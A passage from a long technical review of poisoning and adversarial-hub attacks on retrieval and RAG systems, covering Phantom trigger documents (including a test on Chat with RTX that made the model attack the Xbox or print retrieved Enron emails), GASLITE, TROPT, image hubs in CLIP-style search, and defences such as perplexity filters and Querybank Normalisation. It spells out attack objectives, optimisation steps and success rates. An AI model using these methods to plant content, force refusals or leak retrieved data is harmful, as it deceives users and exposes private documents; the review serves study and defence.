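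The researchers also tested documents without a generator string on two closed models. GPT-3.5 Turbo refused to answer 51 to 68% of trigger queries, and GPT-4 refused 11 to 25%. The paper doesn't report how often either model refuses these queries without the poisoned document. Both models are several generations old.

### The test on Chat with RTX

Chat with RTX is an NVIDIA application that runs RAG over a user's own files on a home computer. NVIDIA did not disclose the application's embedding model. Chaudhari and colleagues installed it with the default settings, which pass four documents to a version of the language model Mistral 7B. They then planted a passage they had written with Contriever.

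In one test, the corpus was the small set of gaming articles that came with the application, and the trigger was "Xbox". The planted document ranked first, and the model wrote an attack on the Xbox as instructed. In another test, the corpus was about 50,000 emails from the collapsed energy company Enron, and the trigger was "credit". The search did not retrieve the planted document for a question about finance tips that lacked the trigger. When a similar question included the word, the search retrieved the document, and the model printed the emails retrieved alongside it. The group reported the attack to NVIDIA.

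These are individual demonstrations, with no success rate over many questions. They are also hard to reconcile with the failed transfers to DPR and ANCE. The smaller corpora may explain part of the difference, because a poisoned document competes with far fewer texts among 50,000 emails than among 8 million passages. In the Xbox test, the command also named the Xbox, which would have helped the document match. The undisclosed model may also resemble Contriever.

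### What a retrieval counter sees

Suppose a company's staff ask 1,000 questions in a month and 20 of them mention an iPhone. In those 20, staff ask who pays for a cracked screen, whether the parking app runs on an iPhone, and how to set up email on one. The invented figures below show how many questions have each document in their top five results.

| Document | 20 iPhone questions | 980 other questions | Hub rate over all questions |
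|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger document | 19 | 0 | 1.9% |
| Genuine iPhone set-up guide | 14 | 0 | 1.4% |
| Genuine password page | 1 | 49 | 5.0% |
| Universal hub | 17 | 833 | 85.0% |

A detector that counts retrievals over all questions finds the universal hub at once. The trigger document ranks below the password page, and any threshold low enough to catch it would also flag the password page. In general, a document's overall hub rate is

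H = p · h_in + (1 − p) · h_out

where p is the share of queries with the trigger, and h_in and h_out are the document's hub rates among queries with and without it. If h_out is zero, H can never exceed p. A trigger that occurs in one question in 1,000 keeps the document at about 0.1%, no higher than Pathak and Sharma's median natural hub. A defender who runs 1,000 random probe queries would also have a 37% chance of including none with the trigger.

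Counting retrievals separately within groups of related queries removes the dilution, and the same method applies to concept-specific image hubs. But queries that share a trigger word may not share a subject, so they may be scattered over several groups, and the defender does not know which word to look for. Even among the iPhone questions, the set-up guide scores 70% and the trigger document 95%, and a legitimate page on a narrow subject could score higher still.

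### Later tests and defences

Kim and colleagues, who developed the masked-word check in *Safeguarding RAG Pipelines with GMTP*, got Phantom to work with DPR, though under conditions easier for the attacker. They planted five documents, appended "iPhone" to ordinary test questions and retrieved ten passages. With no defence, Llama2-7B-Chat gave the refusal the attacker wanted on 24.0% of questions from Natural Questions, 38.5% from MS MARCO and 60.0% from HotpotQA.

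Filters that examine the text of each retrieved passage avoided the counting problem because they don't depend on how often a document is retrieved. A perplexity filter and the masked-word check each removed every Phantom document on all three corpora. A filter on embedding length removed 13.4% on MS MARCO and none on the other two. Its score on those two was slightly negative, probably because the system replaced each rejected passage with the next-best match, which was sometimes another poisoned one. The same filter worked well with Contriever, the model on which HotFlip passages tend to have unusually long embeddings. If Contriever retrieves Phantom's passages largely because their embeddings are long, the high retrieval rates would not carry over to systems that scale every embedding to length 1.

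The perplexity filter succeeded because Phantom's retrieval string is gibberish. When the same group wrote the iPhone documents with Adversarial Decoding, which favours readable text, the filter caught 54.8% of them on Natural Questions, 61.7% on HotpotQA and 21.0% on MS MARCO. The readable documents were also less effective, producing the refusal on only 9.5 to 20.5% of questions. The masked-word check still removed all of them, but it also discarded useful passages. On MS MARCO with no attack, it lowered nDCG@10, a score from 0 to 1 for how high the relevant passages rank, from 0.171 to 0.114.

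## GASLITE: how many queries a single text passage can capture

A Phantom document relies on users typing a particular word. In *GASLITEing the Retrieval*, Ben-Tov and Sharif (2024) measured how many queries a planted passage can reach when the attacker knows the exact question, only its subject, or almost nothing about it. Their white-box attack, GASLITE, assumes that the attacker can add text to the corpus but cannot read the existing passages. They tested it on nine embedding models with the MS MARCO corpus and counted a query as captured when at least one planted passage appeared in its top ten results.

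### What the attacker knows about the queries

The paper's three settings are Knows All, Knows What and Knows (Almost) Nothing. In Knows All, the attacker has the exact query and writes one passage for it. The tests used 50 queries.

In the Knows What setting, the attacker knows the subject and has a sample of queries about it. This resembles ordinary search-engine manipulation, such as a phone seller trying to reach people who ask about phones. The researchers chose eight nouns that each appear in 116 to 494 MS MARCO queries: Potter, iPhone, vaccine, sandwich, flower, mortgage, Boston and golf. They gave the attacker half of these queries and tested the attack on the other half.

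In the Knows (Almost) Nothing setting, users may ask about anything, so a passage that succeeds is a universal hub. The attacker had 25,000 general queries, and the attack was tested on about 7,000 others.

### How GASLITE writes a passage

Each passage opens with a readable message and ends with an optimised string:

p = info ⊕ trigger

For Harry Potter, the message is a sentence calling the hero self-absorbed. The passage ends with 100 tokens that usually read as nonsense. In GASLITE, "trigger" means this ending, whereas in Phantom it means a word in the user's query. The message comes first because readers give more weight to what they read first. Including it lowers success only slightly, from 58.7% to 52.6% in a test on three subjects.

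The attacker wants the passage a to beat the entry score s(q) for as many queries as possible:

share(a) = (1/|Q|) Σ 1[E(q) · E(a) > s(q)]

The bracket equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The attacker cannot compute s(q) without the corpus, and a count that jumps from 0 to 1 has no useful gradient. GASLITE therefore maximises the passage's average similarity to the sample queries, as the 2023 attack did, by optimising the passage toward their centroid, c.

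A passage's average similarity to a set of queries is an imperfect substitute for the number of queries it captures. Suppose ten queries all have an entry score of 0.85. A passage with a similarity of 0.84 to each of them captures none. A passage with 0.90 to three queries and 0.70 to the other seven has a lower average, 0.76, but captures three. The mismatch matters most when the queries differ widely.

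To plant several passages, GASLITE clusters the sample queries as the 2023 attack does. Ben-Tov and Sharif prove that finding the best division of these queries is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently for large sets.

### How the search differs from HotFlip

The 2023 version of HotFlip replaced one token per step. GASLITE repeats the following steps 100 times:

1. Make 50 copies of the ending, each with one random token changed, and average their gradients. The average predicts the effect of a replacement better than the single gradient that HotFlip uses.
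2. Pick 20 token positions at random.
3. At one of these positions, take the 128 tokens that the averaged gradient rates highest. Discard any whose use would produce a passage that changes when software converts it to text and back to tokens.
4. Run the model on the remaining candidates and keep the best. Then move to the next position, building on the replacements already made.

The check in step 3 is needed because an attacker publishes text, which the embedding model splits into tokens again. If it splits the text at different points, the passage no longer works as optimised. Zhong and colleagues assumed that the attacker controls the tokens directly, so their success rates may be too high for an attacker who can only submit text.

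Ben-Tov and Sharif removed each of GASLITE's features in turn while writing one Harry Potter passage for E5, a widely used open model. With the full method, the passage captured 84.6% of the queries used to write it. This fell to 80.7% when they changed only one position per round, 74.4% without the text check, and 71.2% with a single gradient. When they also replaced the centroid with a sum over separate queries, it fell to 7.2%, mainly because each step became much slower. A passage took just under an hour on one graphics card.

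### One passage for one question or one subject

When the attacker knew the query, a single passage crafted for it ranked first for each of the 50 queries on all nine models. Passages made by just pasting the query after the attacker's message reached the top ten for 31 to 96% of queries, depending on the model.

The next table shows the results of the one-subject tests, averaged over the eight subjects. Each figure is the percentage of unseen queries with a planted passage in the top ten results.

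| Embedding model | Similarity measure | 1 passage | 10 passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | Dot product | 99.9 | 100.0 |
| Contriever-ms | Dot product | 99.2 | 99.9 |
| Arctic | Cosine | 51.4 | 79.0 |
| E5 | Cosine | 42.6 | 70.4 |
| ANCE | Dot product | 29.2 | 61.0 |
| mMPNet | Dot product | 24.7 | 55.6 |
| GTR-T5 | Cosine | 17.0 | 45.0 |
| MiniLM | Cosine | 12.4 | 37.9 |
| aMPNet | Cosine | 5.0 | 26.5 |

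One passage among 8.8 million is a poisoning rate of about 0.00001%. Except on the two Contriever models, that passage captured about 5% to 50% of the queries on its subject. With the same message and an ending of the same length, the 2023 attack captured 17.4% on E5, while GASLITE captured 42.6%.

Overlap between the attacker's sample and the test queries explains only part of the attack's success. On the 30% of test queries least similar to any in the sample, success fell from 72% to 59% for mortgages and from 64% to 57% for the iPhone. An attacker with no real queries can ask a language model to invent some, which sometimes worked about as well.

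Ending the passages with a good overview of the subject was much less effective than GASLITE. The researchers had a language model summarise the top results for the sample queries and used the summaries as the endings. With ten passages on E5, this method captured 18% of Harry Potter queries and 2% of mortgage queries, compared with 81% and 72% for GASLITE.

In another E5 test, ten passages advertising an invented phone brand reached the top ten for 76% of phone-buying queries. The same advertisement without the optimised ending never did. Before the attack, the iPhone had appeared in the top ten for 77.5% of these queries, and about 115,000 MS MARCO passages contain words related to it.

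### One passage for every kind of question

On most of the nine models tested, a single GASLITE passage reached the top ten for 0% of general queries. Even 100 passages captured fewer than 20% of these queries on seven of the models.

To find out whether better text could capture more queries, Ben-Tov and Sharif simulated a perfect attack by placing a vector exactly at the centroid of each cluster of queries, without writing any text. For dot-product models, they gave the vector a length that only 1% of genuine passage vectors exceed. An attacker who submits text can't place a vector directly, but the simulation shows how well text would do if its embedding matched the target exactly.

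For queries on a single subject, text passages came close to the ideal vectors. The Harry Potter passage for E5 had a cosine similarity of 0.975 with the centroid of its queries, and ten passages achieved most of the ideal vectors' success on every model. The gap was far wider for general queries. The table compares 100 text passages with 100 ideal vectors, again by the percentage of MS MARCO test queries captured in the top ten.

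| Embedding model | Text passages | Ideal vectors | Text as a share of ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 93.6 | 96.1 | 97% |
| Contriever-ms | 53.9 | 62.0 | 87% |
| Arctic | 18.6 | 81.1 | 23% |
| ANCE | 12.9 | 39.0 | 33% |
| E5 | 9.5 | 47.1 | 20% |
| mMPNet | 5.7 | 18.5 | 31% |
| GTR-T5 | 3.4 | 11.5 | 30% |
| MiniLM | 0.9 | 1.3 | 72% |
| aMPNet | 0.5 | 1.1 | 46% |

The low rates have two explanations, depending on the model. On MiniLM and aMPNet, even 100 vectors in ideal positions capture about 1% of queries, so a better way of writing text would barely help the attacker. On Arctic and E5, good positions exist, but GASLITE could not find text that embeds there, though a stronger search might.

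A passage could also capture more queries than the ideal vector. A centroid maximises average similarity rather than the number of queries captured, and k-means does not always divide the queries in the best way. With a dot-product model, a passage's embedding can also be longer than the ideal vector.

If the 100 passages on E5 capture mostly different queries, each captures about 0.1% of queries. That is close to the rate for the median natural hub that Pathak and Sharma found, although their corpus was much smaller. Many of the passages rank just outside the top ten. On E5, at least one appeared in the top 100 for 56% of queries. This matters for systems that retrieve a long list and then reorder it with a second model.

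The result also depends on the corpus and its queries. On Natural Questions, whose corpus is smaller, 100 text passages captured 45.4% of queries on E5 and 3.7% on MiniLM. The ideal vectors captured 85.1% and 5.1%.

### Why some models are easier to poison

Ben-Tov and Sharif report that susceptibility correlates with the similarity measure, the geometry of the embedding space and the variety of the targeted queries. They leave the causes to later work.

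Like the 2023 attack, GASLITE exploits the dot product's tendency to give long embeddings higher scores. Under Contriever, a passage containing the exact query had an average similarity of 1.41 to it, while a GASLITE passage reached 3.45. But the dot product alone does not make a model easy to poison. In the first table, ANCE and mMPNet, which also use it, resisted better than the cosine models Arctic and E5. ANCE probably behaves much like a cosine model because its final step, layer normalisation, keeps embeddings at roughly the same length. Ben-Tov and Sharif leave open why mMPNet limits long embeddings.

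A filter that rejects any passage whose embedding is longer than the longest genuine one worked against ordinary GASLITE passages for Contriever-ms. With a penalty for embedding length added to the attack's objective, ten passages captured 9.6% of one-subject queries despite the filter, compared with 99.9% for ten ordinary passages without the filter. Embedding length therefore accounts for most, but not all, of this model's weakness.

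The effect of anisotropy follows from the objective. If all embeddings have length 1, the average cosine between a vector v and the queries is c · v. This is largest when v points along c, where it equals |c|, the length of the centroid. The square of |c| is the average cosine over all pairs of queries, so

best average cosine = √(average cosine between queries)

If the queries have an average cosine of 0.7 with each other, one ideal vector can have an average cosine of 0.84 with them, but this falls to 0.22 if the queries average only 0.05 with each other.

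One passage can fail against general queries even in a strongly anisotropic space because genuine passages also score highly there. For one query under E5, the three best genuine passages scored 0.89 to 0.91, so a passage with an average similarity of 0.84 would usually rank below them.

The average cosine between an offensive statement and unrelated queries gives a rough idea of how the cosine models differ. It was 0.69 under E5, 0.40 under GTR-T5, 0.17 under Arctic, 0.02 under MiniLM and about zero under aMPNet. MiniLM and aMPNet were also the hardest to poison. But Arctic was the easiest cosine model to poison despite its fairly low average, so anisotropy cannot be the whole explanation.

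Varied queries are harder to capture because their embeddings cover a wider region. This also makes some subjects harder to capture than others. On the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 embedding model, ten passages captured 74% of Harry Potter queries but 26% of iPhone queries. The average over all eight subjects was 43% for Qwen3, 53% for GTE-ModernBERT and 20% for Stella, so newer models are also vulnerable.

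### The 2026 tests with TROPT

All these attacks use the parameters of the model they target. GASLITE passages rarely worked on a different model unless the two were related, as Arctic and E5 are. *TROPT* (Ben-Tov and Sharif, 2026) presents an open-source toolkit for searching for strings that make a model behave in a chosen way. The paper also tests an attacker who can only send text to a closed model and read the returned embedding.

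The researchers planted ten passages in the full MS MARCO corpus, this time targeting only Harry Potter queries. They used GASLITE for E5 and random search for OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, because its parameters are not public. Random search changes a few neighbouring tokens at random, requests the new embedding, and keeps the change if it is closer to the centroid. They optimised on 61 queries and tested on 62 others.

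The passages reached the top ten for 72 to 76% of the 62 test queries on the two models, a difference of about two queries. The OpenAI result matters more because it shows that keeping a model's parameters private does not prevent this kind of attack when outsiders can request embeddings freely. It covers one proprietary model, one subject and ten passages, so it does not show what a single chunk would do, or whether any number of passages could capture general queries on that model.

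The toolkit also allowed a comparison of 14 search methods on four embedding models, each with the same computing budget. Every run optimised a 30-token ending for one passage on one of the eight subjects. The best three were PAL and MAC, both variants of GCG, and GCG itself, which Phantom extended. GASLITE was not among the leaders, although the 2024 paper had found it better than GCG with 100-token endings. The settings differ, so this does not settle which method is best, but on models such as Arctic and E5, text can probably achieve more on general queries than GASLITE's results show.

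### An attack with no queries and no access to the model

Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Someone Hid It!*, studied an attacker with even less access, who cannot see the queries, the corpus or the embedding model, and cannot send the model any text. This attacker adds ten tokens to an existing document so that searches on the document's subject stop finding it, whereas a hub document is meant to be retrieved for many unrelated queries.

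The method uses a substitute model, g, and asks a language model to write sample queries from the document. It then looks for the altered document d′ that solves

min over d′ of max over X in the topic of sim(g(d′), g(X))

The search alternates between finding the query X closest to the document (the inner maximum) and changing the added tokens to move the document away from that query (the outer minimum). If the substitute model and the real one group texts by subject in similar ways, a document that moves out of its subject's group in the substitute should also move out of it in the real model.

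The tests covered seven embedding models and four corpora of 50,000 to 62,000 documents. The effect was largest on Qwen1.5-7B, which is from the same family as the substitute model. The share of relevant documents in its top 50 fell from 44.2% to 37.5%. For the Qwen3 embedding model, the share barely changed, from 33.3% to 32.9%.

"Query-agnostic" in the paper's title means that the attacker does not know the queries, not that the document matches queries of every kind. In one small test, Li, Cao and colleagues reversed the method to promote a document. They picked a random document from the economics corpus and tried to make all 103 economics queries retrieve it. The share of queries with the document in their top 50 rose from 0.23% to 0.60%. These figures probably average several runs, because a single query is 0.97% of the set. The attack made little difference, and all the queries were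 on one subject.

### What one chunk can do in a broad corpus

In a general search engine, a passage that dominates one subject is still retrieved for few queries overall. MS MARCO has about half a million queries, and the most common of the eight subjects, vaccines, appears in 494 of them, or 0.1%. On E5, one passage captures 43% of a subject's queries on average, which for vaccines would give an overall hub rate of about 0.04%. One well-crafted chunk can therefore capture a large share of a subject's queries on a model like E5 without becoming a hub for the whole corpus. Models like Contriever are exceptions, because the 2023 attack had already made one passage a universal hub on them.

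Many RAG systems cover only one subject. Ben-Tov and Sharif loaded the seven Harry Potter books into OpenWebUI, a chat application that used MiniLM for search, and inserted ten passages, unchanged from their MS MARCO tests, at random places in the first book. OpenWebUI split the books into its own chunks, often joining a planted passage to ordinary story text. For 13 of 20 questions about Harry's character, at least one of the top three chunks contained the planted message. Without the optimised endings, the message appeared for one question. Because every user of a single-subject system asks about the same subject, a passage written for that subject can behave like a universal hub, even on a model where 100 passages captured under 1% of general queries.

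## One image retrieved for 21,000 of 25,000 captions

On models such as E5 and Arctic, GASLITE fell short on general queries largely because it could not find words that embed in the best position. An attacker using an image doesn't need to find words and can instead shift every pixel slightly in whichever direction helps, while the picture still looks much the same. In *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval*, Zhang, Suya and colleagues (2024) used this method to make a single image that a search ranked first for about 21,000 of 25,000 captions.

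### Pictures and words in one space

A multi-modal embedding model maps different kinds of input into the same vector space. CLIP, the best-known example, handles images and text. Its training moves the embeddings of matching images and captions closer together and those of mismatched pairs further apart. ImageBind handles six kinds of input and AudioCLIP handles three. A photo library can use such a model to answer a typed query by comparing the query's embedding with that of every stored image. The stored images are called the gallery.

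Many galleries accept pictures from outsiders, for example on social media or in product listings. The attacker uploads one image, perhaps an advertisement, and wants it to come up whatever people search for. In the main tests, the attack is white-box and the attacker has 100 sample captions. The attacker does not need to see the other images in the gallery.

### Moving an image towards the centre of the captions

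The attack first averages the sample captions' embeddings, each scaled to length 1:

c = (1/|Q|) Σ E(q) / |E(q)|

It then looks for a small change δ to the starting image g that brings the image's embedding as close as possible to this centroid:

maximise cos(E(g + δ), c), with no entry of δ larger than ε

The bound ε is 16/255, so the attack can change each colour value by at most 16 on the 0 to 255 scale. It runs 1,000 steps of projected gradient descent. Each step computes how a small change in each pixel would affect the cosine, moves all the pixels slightly in the direction that raises it, and pulls back any that have gone past the bound. Unlike words, pixels can change in steps small enough for the gradient to be reliable, so the attack does not have to test candidate changes as HotFlip does.

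The target is the same as in the text attacks, the centre of the queries. (The next section covers a theorem about such central points.) A short calculation shows why 100 captions are enough. If the queries have an average cosine of r with each other, the centroid of n sample queries has an average cosine with new queries of roughly

r / √(r + (1 − r)/n)

Zhang and colleagues measured r = 0.219 between texts in ImageBind. With that value, the formula gives 0.40 for 10 captions, 0.46 for 100, and never more than 0.47, however many captions are used. The gains in their experiments also levelled off at around 100 captions.

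The attacker has to aim at the centroid, the average of the sample captions, rather than at a typical caption. When the researchers replaced the centroid with the medoid, the sample caption closest to all the others, the hub ranked first for only 11.8% of queries, down from 85.1%.

### One image in a gallery of 5,000

The main test used MS COCO, a public set of photographs with five human-written captions each. The gallery had 5,000 images, and their 25,000 captions served as queries. For each embedding model, the group made 100 hubs from randomly chosen gallery images and added them one at a time. The table gives averages as percentages of captions.

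| Embedding model | Hub ranked first | Hub in top ten | Correct image first, no hub | Correct image first, with hub |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP-RN50 | 97.6 | 99.7 | 28.3 | 1.4 |
| ImageBind | 85.1 | 99.0 | 48.4 | 10.9 |
| OpenCLIP-ViT | 84.4 | 98.9 | 48.5 | 11.3 |
| AudioCLIP | 62.0 | 87.5 | 18.8 | 8.8 |

The two OpenCLIP models are open versions of CLIP with different image encoders. AudioCLIP was the most resistant, but it retrieved the correct image so rarely even before the attack that few people would choose it for this task. Its results also varied most from hub to hub, with a standard deviation of 18.7 points, compared with 1.6 to 3.5 for the others.

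On ImageBind, the adversarial hub was the top result for 21,136 captions, compared with 102 for the strongest natural hub. An average image would be the top result for five. Halving the perturbation bound from 16/255 to 8/255 still left the adversarial hub first for 62.8% of captions, and quadrupling the original bound to 64/255 raised its share only to 91.5%.

The hub can fill only one place in each set of results. With the hub in the gallery, ImageBind still ranked the correct image in the top ten for 79.8% of captions, down from 81.0%. A system that passes on ten results therefore gets the hub along with nearly everything it would have retrieved without it, though someone who looks only at the first result is badly misled.

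The attack also works on audio. In a gallery of 816 audio clips, one altered clip ranked first for 52.2% of text descriptions with ImageBind and 58.0% with AudioCLIP.

### Why the hub beats the correct picture

In ImageBind, the average cosine similarity between a caption and its own image is only 0.311. Search still works because the average between a random image and all the captions is 0.014. Training rewards the model for scoring the right pair above the wrong ones, which doesn't require a high score.

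Captions resemble each other much more than they resemble images. Their centre has an average cosine of 0.454 with the captions, close to the 0.47 that the formula predicts. An image altered to approach this centre reached 0.392. On average, this hub is therefore closer to a caption than the caption's own image is. These averages cannot give the exact share of captions for which the hub ranks first, but they make 85% easy to understand.

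CLIP embeds images and texts in two distinct clusters, a separation researchers call the modality gap. *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails* (Sato, Kiyama and colleagues, 2026) measures the gap by the vector g from the average text embedding to the average image embedding. Ordinary photographs stay in the image cluster, but the altered image lies near the captions, where almost no other images compete with it.

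Gallery size therefore probably matters less here than corpus size does in text search, because the hub tends to outrank even the correct image. But the gallery in this test had only 5,000 images, and the group did not test how the hub performs as the gallery grows.

### Searching images with images

The advantage largely disappears when the query is also an image. Zhang and colleagues tested this on bird photographs, with 200 images in the gallery, one per species, and 5,724 as queries. The hub ranked first for 5.5% of queries with ImageBind and 4.1% with OpenCLIP-ViT, the two strongest models on this task. It ranked first for 20.0% with OpenCLIP-RN50 and 13.3% with AudioCLIP, which are weaker.

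They conjecture that a similarity high enough to outrank items from another modality is too low to outrank items from the same one. Their figures support this. Images in ImageBind have an average cosine similarity of 0.292 with each other, so a point at their centre could average √0.292 = 0.54 with image queries, which is higher than a hub can achieve with captions. The hub still does worse on image queries because another photograph of the same bird scores even higher.

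In text-to-text search, as in image-to-image search, the query and the correct result are the same type of data, and GASLITE's general passages ranked below genuine ones on most models. The 85% result for an image is therefore weak evidence of what one text chunk can do in a corpus of text, and the image-to-image result is a better guide.

Even that result is not reassuring for systems that retrieve several items, because the bird hub reached the top ten for 87.7% of queries with ImageBind and 90.7% with OpenCLIP-ViT. An image picked at random from the 200-image gallery would be in the top ten for about 5% of queries. All the queries were about birds, so the test is more like GASLITE's Harry Potter library than a general search engine.

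### One real text as a hub for pictures

If the gap helps an image get retrieved for text queries, it should also help a text get retrieved for image queries. Deguchi, Chousa and Sakai (2026) tested this in *One Single Hub Text Breaks CLIP*, using a search that takes a photograph and returns captions.

The researchers computed the centre of the image embeddings for a set of tuning photographs and trained a model that turns embeddings back into text. They used this model to generate 4,096 texts from the centre and kept the best one. They then replaced its tokens one at a time, trying the whole vocabulary at each position and carrying several candidate texts forward. The method needs the attacked model's embeddings but not its parameters. For one CLIP model, it took about three and a half hours on eight GPUs and produced a 23-token text.

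The table shows the percentage of photographs whose top result was a correct caption, before and after the one text was added to the collection.

| Embedding model | MS COCO, before | MS COCO, after | Flickr30k, before | Flickr30k, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 50.5 | 44.2 | 78.0 | 70.0 |
| AltCLIP | 57.9 | 50.4 | 85.5 | 69.6 |
| LAION ViT-g | 64.7 | 59.7 | 91.4 | 88.6 |
| DFN5B ViT-H-378 | 70.4 | 41.1 | 92.2 | 63.4 |

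Adding an ordinary caption changed almost nothing, so the hub text caused the drop. Each percentage point lost means that the text displaced a correct caption from first place for 1% of the photographs. On the last model in the table, which was also the most accurate, the text therefore ranked first for at least 29.3% of MS COCO photographs, and probably for more, since it must also have displaced some wrong captions.

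This real text ranks first for a large share of unrelated queries, which GASLITE could not achieve with general questions on most models. However, the queries are images, so the text has the same advantage that the altered image had with captions. Deguchi and colleagues' plot of the search shows the text's embedding leaving the cluster of text embeddings and moving towards the centre of the image embeddings. The final text is gibberish, and they acknowledge that a language model could probably detect it.

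Closing the gap between image and text embeddings can create new hubs. One correction moves every image embedding x to x − αg and every text embedding t to t + αg. For a given image, this changes the similarity of text t by −α(g · t), apart from amounts that are the same for every text, so the texts farthest from the images in the direction of g gain most. Sato and colleagues tested this correction on ten image-classification datasets, where CLIP picks the best label for a picture. As α increased, accuracy rose and then fell, and the predictions became concentrated on a few labels. The gain this formula gives each label had an average rank correlation of 0.74 with how often the model chose that label. The study didn't test planted items, so it doesn't show whether a narrower gap would weaken the attack.

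### Hubs for one subject

An attacker can also make a hub that targets one subject by computing the centroid from only the captions on that subject. Working with MS COCO and ImageBind, Zhang and colleagues defined subjects in two ways. For word-based hubs, they chose 100 words for visible things, such as "cars", and used the captions containing each word. For cluster-based hubs, they divided the 25,000 captions into 1,000 groups with k-means, so "mountain climbing" and "camping" can fall into one group without sharing a word.

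| Hub | Ranked first, target captions | In top ten, target captions | Ranked first, all captions | In top ten, all captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word-based | 28.6% | 61.7% | 0.2% | 0.7% |
| Cluster-based | 100% | 100% | 8.6% | 18.4% |

The cluster-based hubs are also retrieved for many captions outside their clusters. A cluster contains about 25 captions, or 0.1% of the total, but the hub ranked first for 8.6% of all captions. A cluster's centroid contains the direction that all captions share, and the hub attack does not remove it. Phantom removes most of it by subtracting the centroid of other queries, and the same change might make image hubs more selective.

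The word-based result of 28.6% is harder to explain. A universal hub came first for 85% of all captions, so it would presumably beat 28.6% on the captions containing a given word, and a centroid computed from only those captions should do better still. The paper doesn't discuss this. The attack also seems to have used the same captions to make and test each hub. If so, the cluster-based 100% is a best case.

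Another experiment is closer to a real attack because the group made hubs from captions in other datasets and tested them on MS COCO captions. The table shows the percentage of those captions for which the hub ranked first.

| Source of the sample captions | Universal | Word-based | Cluster-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSR-VTT (video clips) | 35.8 | 67.1 | 91.1 |
| AudioCaps (sounds) | 10.6 | 58.9 | 96.7 |
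| CUB-200 (birds) | 4.8 | 18.2 | 71.6 |

Universal hubs work less well when the attacker guesses wrongly about what users ask. Video captions resemble photo captions, and a hub made from them still reached the top ten for 76.8% of MS COCO captions. Captions about birds are a poor guide to captions on other subjects. A subject hub depends much less on guessing correctly, because the attacker needs only some text on the right subject. However, the experiment used the MS COCO captions to draw the cluster boundaries, which a real attacker could not do.

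### When the attacker doesn't have the model

To test a black-box attack, Zhang and colleagues optimised one image against three of their four models and tried it on the fourth. The image ranked first for 76.9% of captions on ImageBind and 76.2% on OpenCLIP-ViT, but for only 0.2% on AudioCLIP and 0.1% on OpenCLIP-RN50. The two high rates are weaker evidence of transfer than they seem, because ImageBind keeps the core visual encoder of OpenCLIP-ViT, so in both cases the attacker had already optimised against a very similar model. As with text, hubs hardly transfer to a model of a different design.

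The group points out that real systems use a small number of encoders, so an attacker can often guess the right family. An attacker can also send altered images to the target model and keep the changes that help. With up to 100,000 requests per hub, this method put the hub first for 0.7 to 5.0% of captions and in the top ten for 15 to 23%. It worked to some extent on all four models, but its results were far below those of the white-box attack.

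Pinecone, a company that sells a vector database, publishes an example application for searching images with images, which uses a proprietary variant of CLIP. The researchers made their hubs with OpenCLIP-ViT and added them to the application's bird gallery without changing its configuration. The hub came first for 7.5% of queries and reached the top five for 31.7%. A random image would reach the top five of a 200-image gallery for 2.5% of queries. With full access to OpenCLIP-ViT, the share in the top five had been 61.0%, so not knowing the exact model roughly halved the effect. The attack therefore works outside the researchers' own code, but they tested it on a demonstration application with a very small gallery.

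### Querybank Normalisation

Researchers had already developed ways to reduce natural hubs in this kind of search. Bogolin, Croitoru and colleagues (2021), in *Cross Modal Retrieval with Querybank Normalisation*, collect a bank of typical queries b₁ … b_N and measure how similar each gallery item is to all of them. An item that is close to everything in the bank gets a lower score. The adjusted score of item x for query q is

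exp(β · sim(q, x)) / Σ exp(β · sim(bᵢ, x))

where β is a constant, usually 20. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Hubness Reduction with Dual Bank Sinkhorn Normalization for Cross-Modal Retrieval*, show that this ranks items exactly as if each had a fixed penalty:

score = sim(q, x) − (1/β) · ln Σ exp(β · sim(bᵢ, x))

The method adjusts the scores for a query only if the query's top match was also the top match for some query in the bank, so that an unsuitable bank doesn't make the results worse.

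On MS COCO with ImageBind, this defence stopped the universal hub almost completely. The hub came first for 0.0% of captions, down from 85.1%, and its median rank went from 1 to about 700. The correct image came first for 49.7% of captions, slightly more often than in the clean gallery without the defence. The hub still reached the top ten for 12.2% of captions, which is a lot for one image among 5,000. The defence had little effect on cluster-based hubs, which came first for 95.3% of their target captions instead of 100%. For word-based hubs, the figure fell from 28.6% to 22.9%.

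Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the bank, whose typical queries are unlike the narrow set that a subject hub targets. An invented example shows how large the effect can be under the penalty formula. The bank has 5,000 captions and β is 20. The search for a new caption compares three images. One caption in the bank fits the correct image, and five are on the subject of the cluster-based hub.

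| Image | Similarity to new caption | Similarity to bank captions | Penalty | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct image | 0.31 | 0.31 to one, 0.01 to the rest | 0.44 | −0.13 |
| Universal hub | 0.39 | 0.39 to all | 0.82 | −0.43 |
| Cluster-based hub | 0.50 | 0.50 to five, 0.05 to the rest | 0.59 | −0.09 |

The universal hub drops to last place, while the cluster-based hub stays first. Its penalty is higher than the correct image's, but not by enough to cancel its lead. A bank ten times larger with the same mix of subjects would not help, because it would add the same 0.12 to every penalty. The defender would need many more captions on the attacked subject, but doesn't know which subject that is.

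The choice of bank matters for natural hubs too. In a video search test, Bogolin and colleagues found that a bank of 5,000 captions from the same dataset raised the share of queries with the correct video ranked first from 14.9% to 17.0%. A bank of 5,000 film descriptions left the share at 14.9%.

One drawback is the amount of computation, since the system must compare every stored item with every bank query. A text corpus of 8.8 million passages and a bank of 5,000 queries would require 44 billion comparisons. Zhang and colleagues argue that a representative bank might need millions or billions of queries, and that repeating the work whenever the gallery changes would take too much computation for large systems. The formula suggests that small updates could take less work, because the system only has to compare a new image with each bank query, compute its penalty, and check whether it is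 now the top match for any of them. This is a small job with a bank of a few thousand queries, but not with billions.

If a system instead updates its penalties once a night, each new image has no penalty until the next run, so a hub uploaded in the morning can be retrieved all day without one. Faster versions of the method also protect less well. One that uses only the bank queries nearest to each item runs more than 100 times as fast, but the universal hub then reached the top ten for 45.2% of captions, compared with 12.2% for the full method. These hubs were not designed to evade either version.

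## The Black-Hole Attack: vectors placed at the centres of clusters

Someone who can write directly to a vector database can choose an embedding without finding text or an image that produces it. *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?*, by Hanxi Li and colleagues, describes an attack that plants vectors close to the centres of the stored ones. The paper calls this the Black-Hole Attack because the planted vectors attract queries from all around them. These are vector hubs, and the results don't show whether any text would embed at those positions.

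The paper came out in April 2026, and an October revision lowered its headline figures. The figures below are from the October version unless attributed to the April version.

### An empty place close to everything
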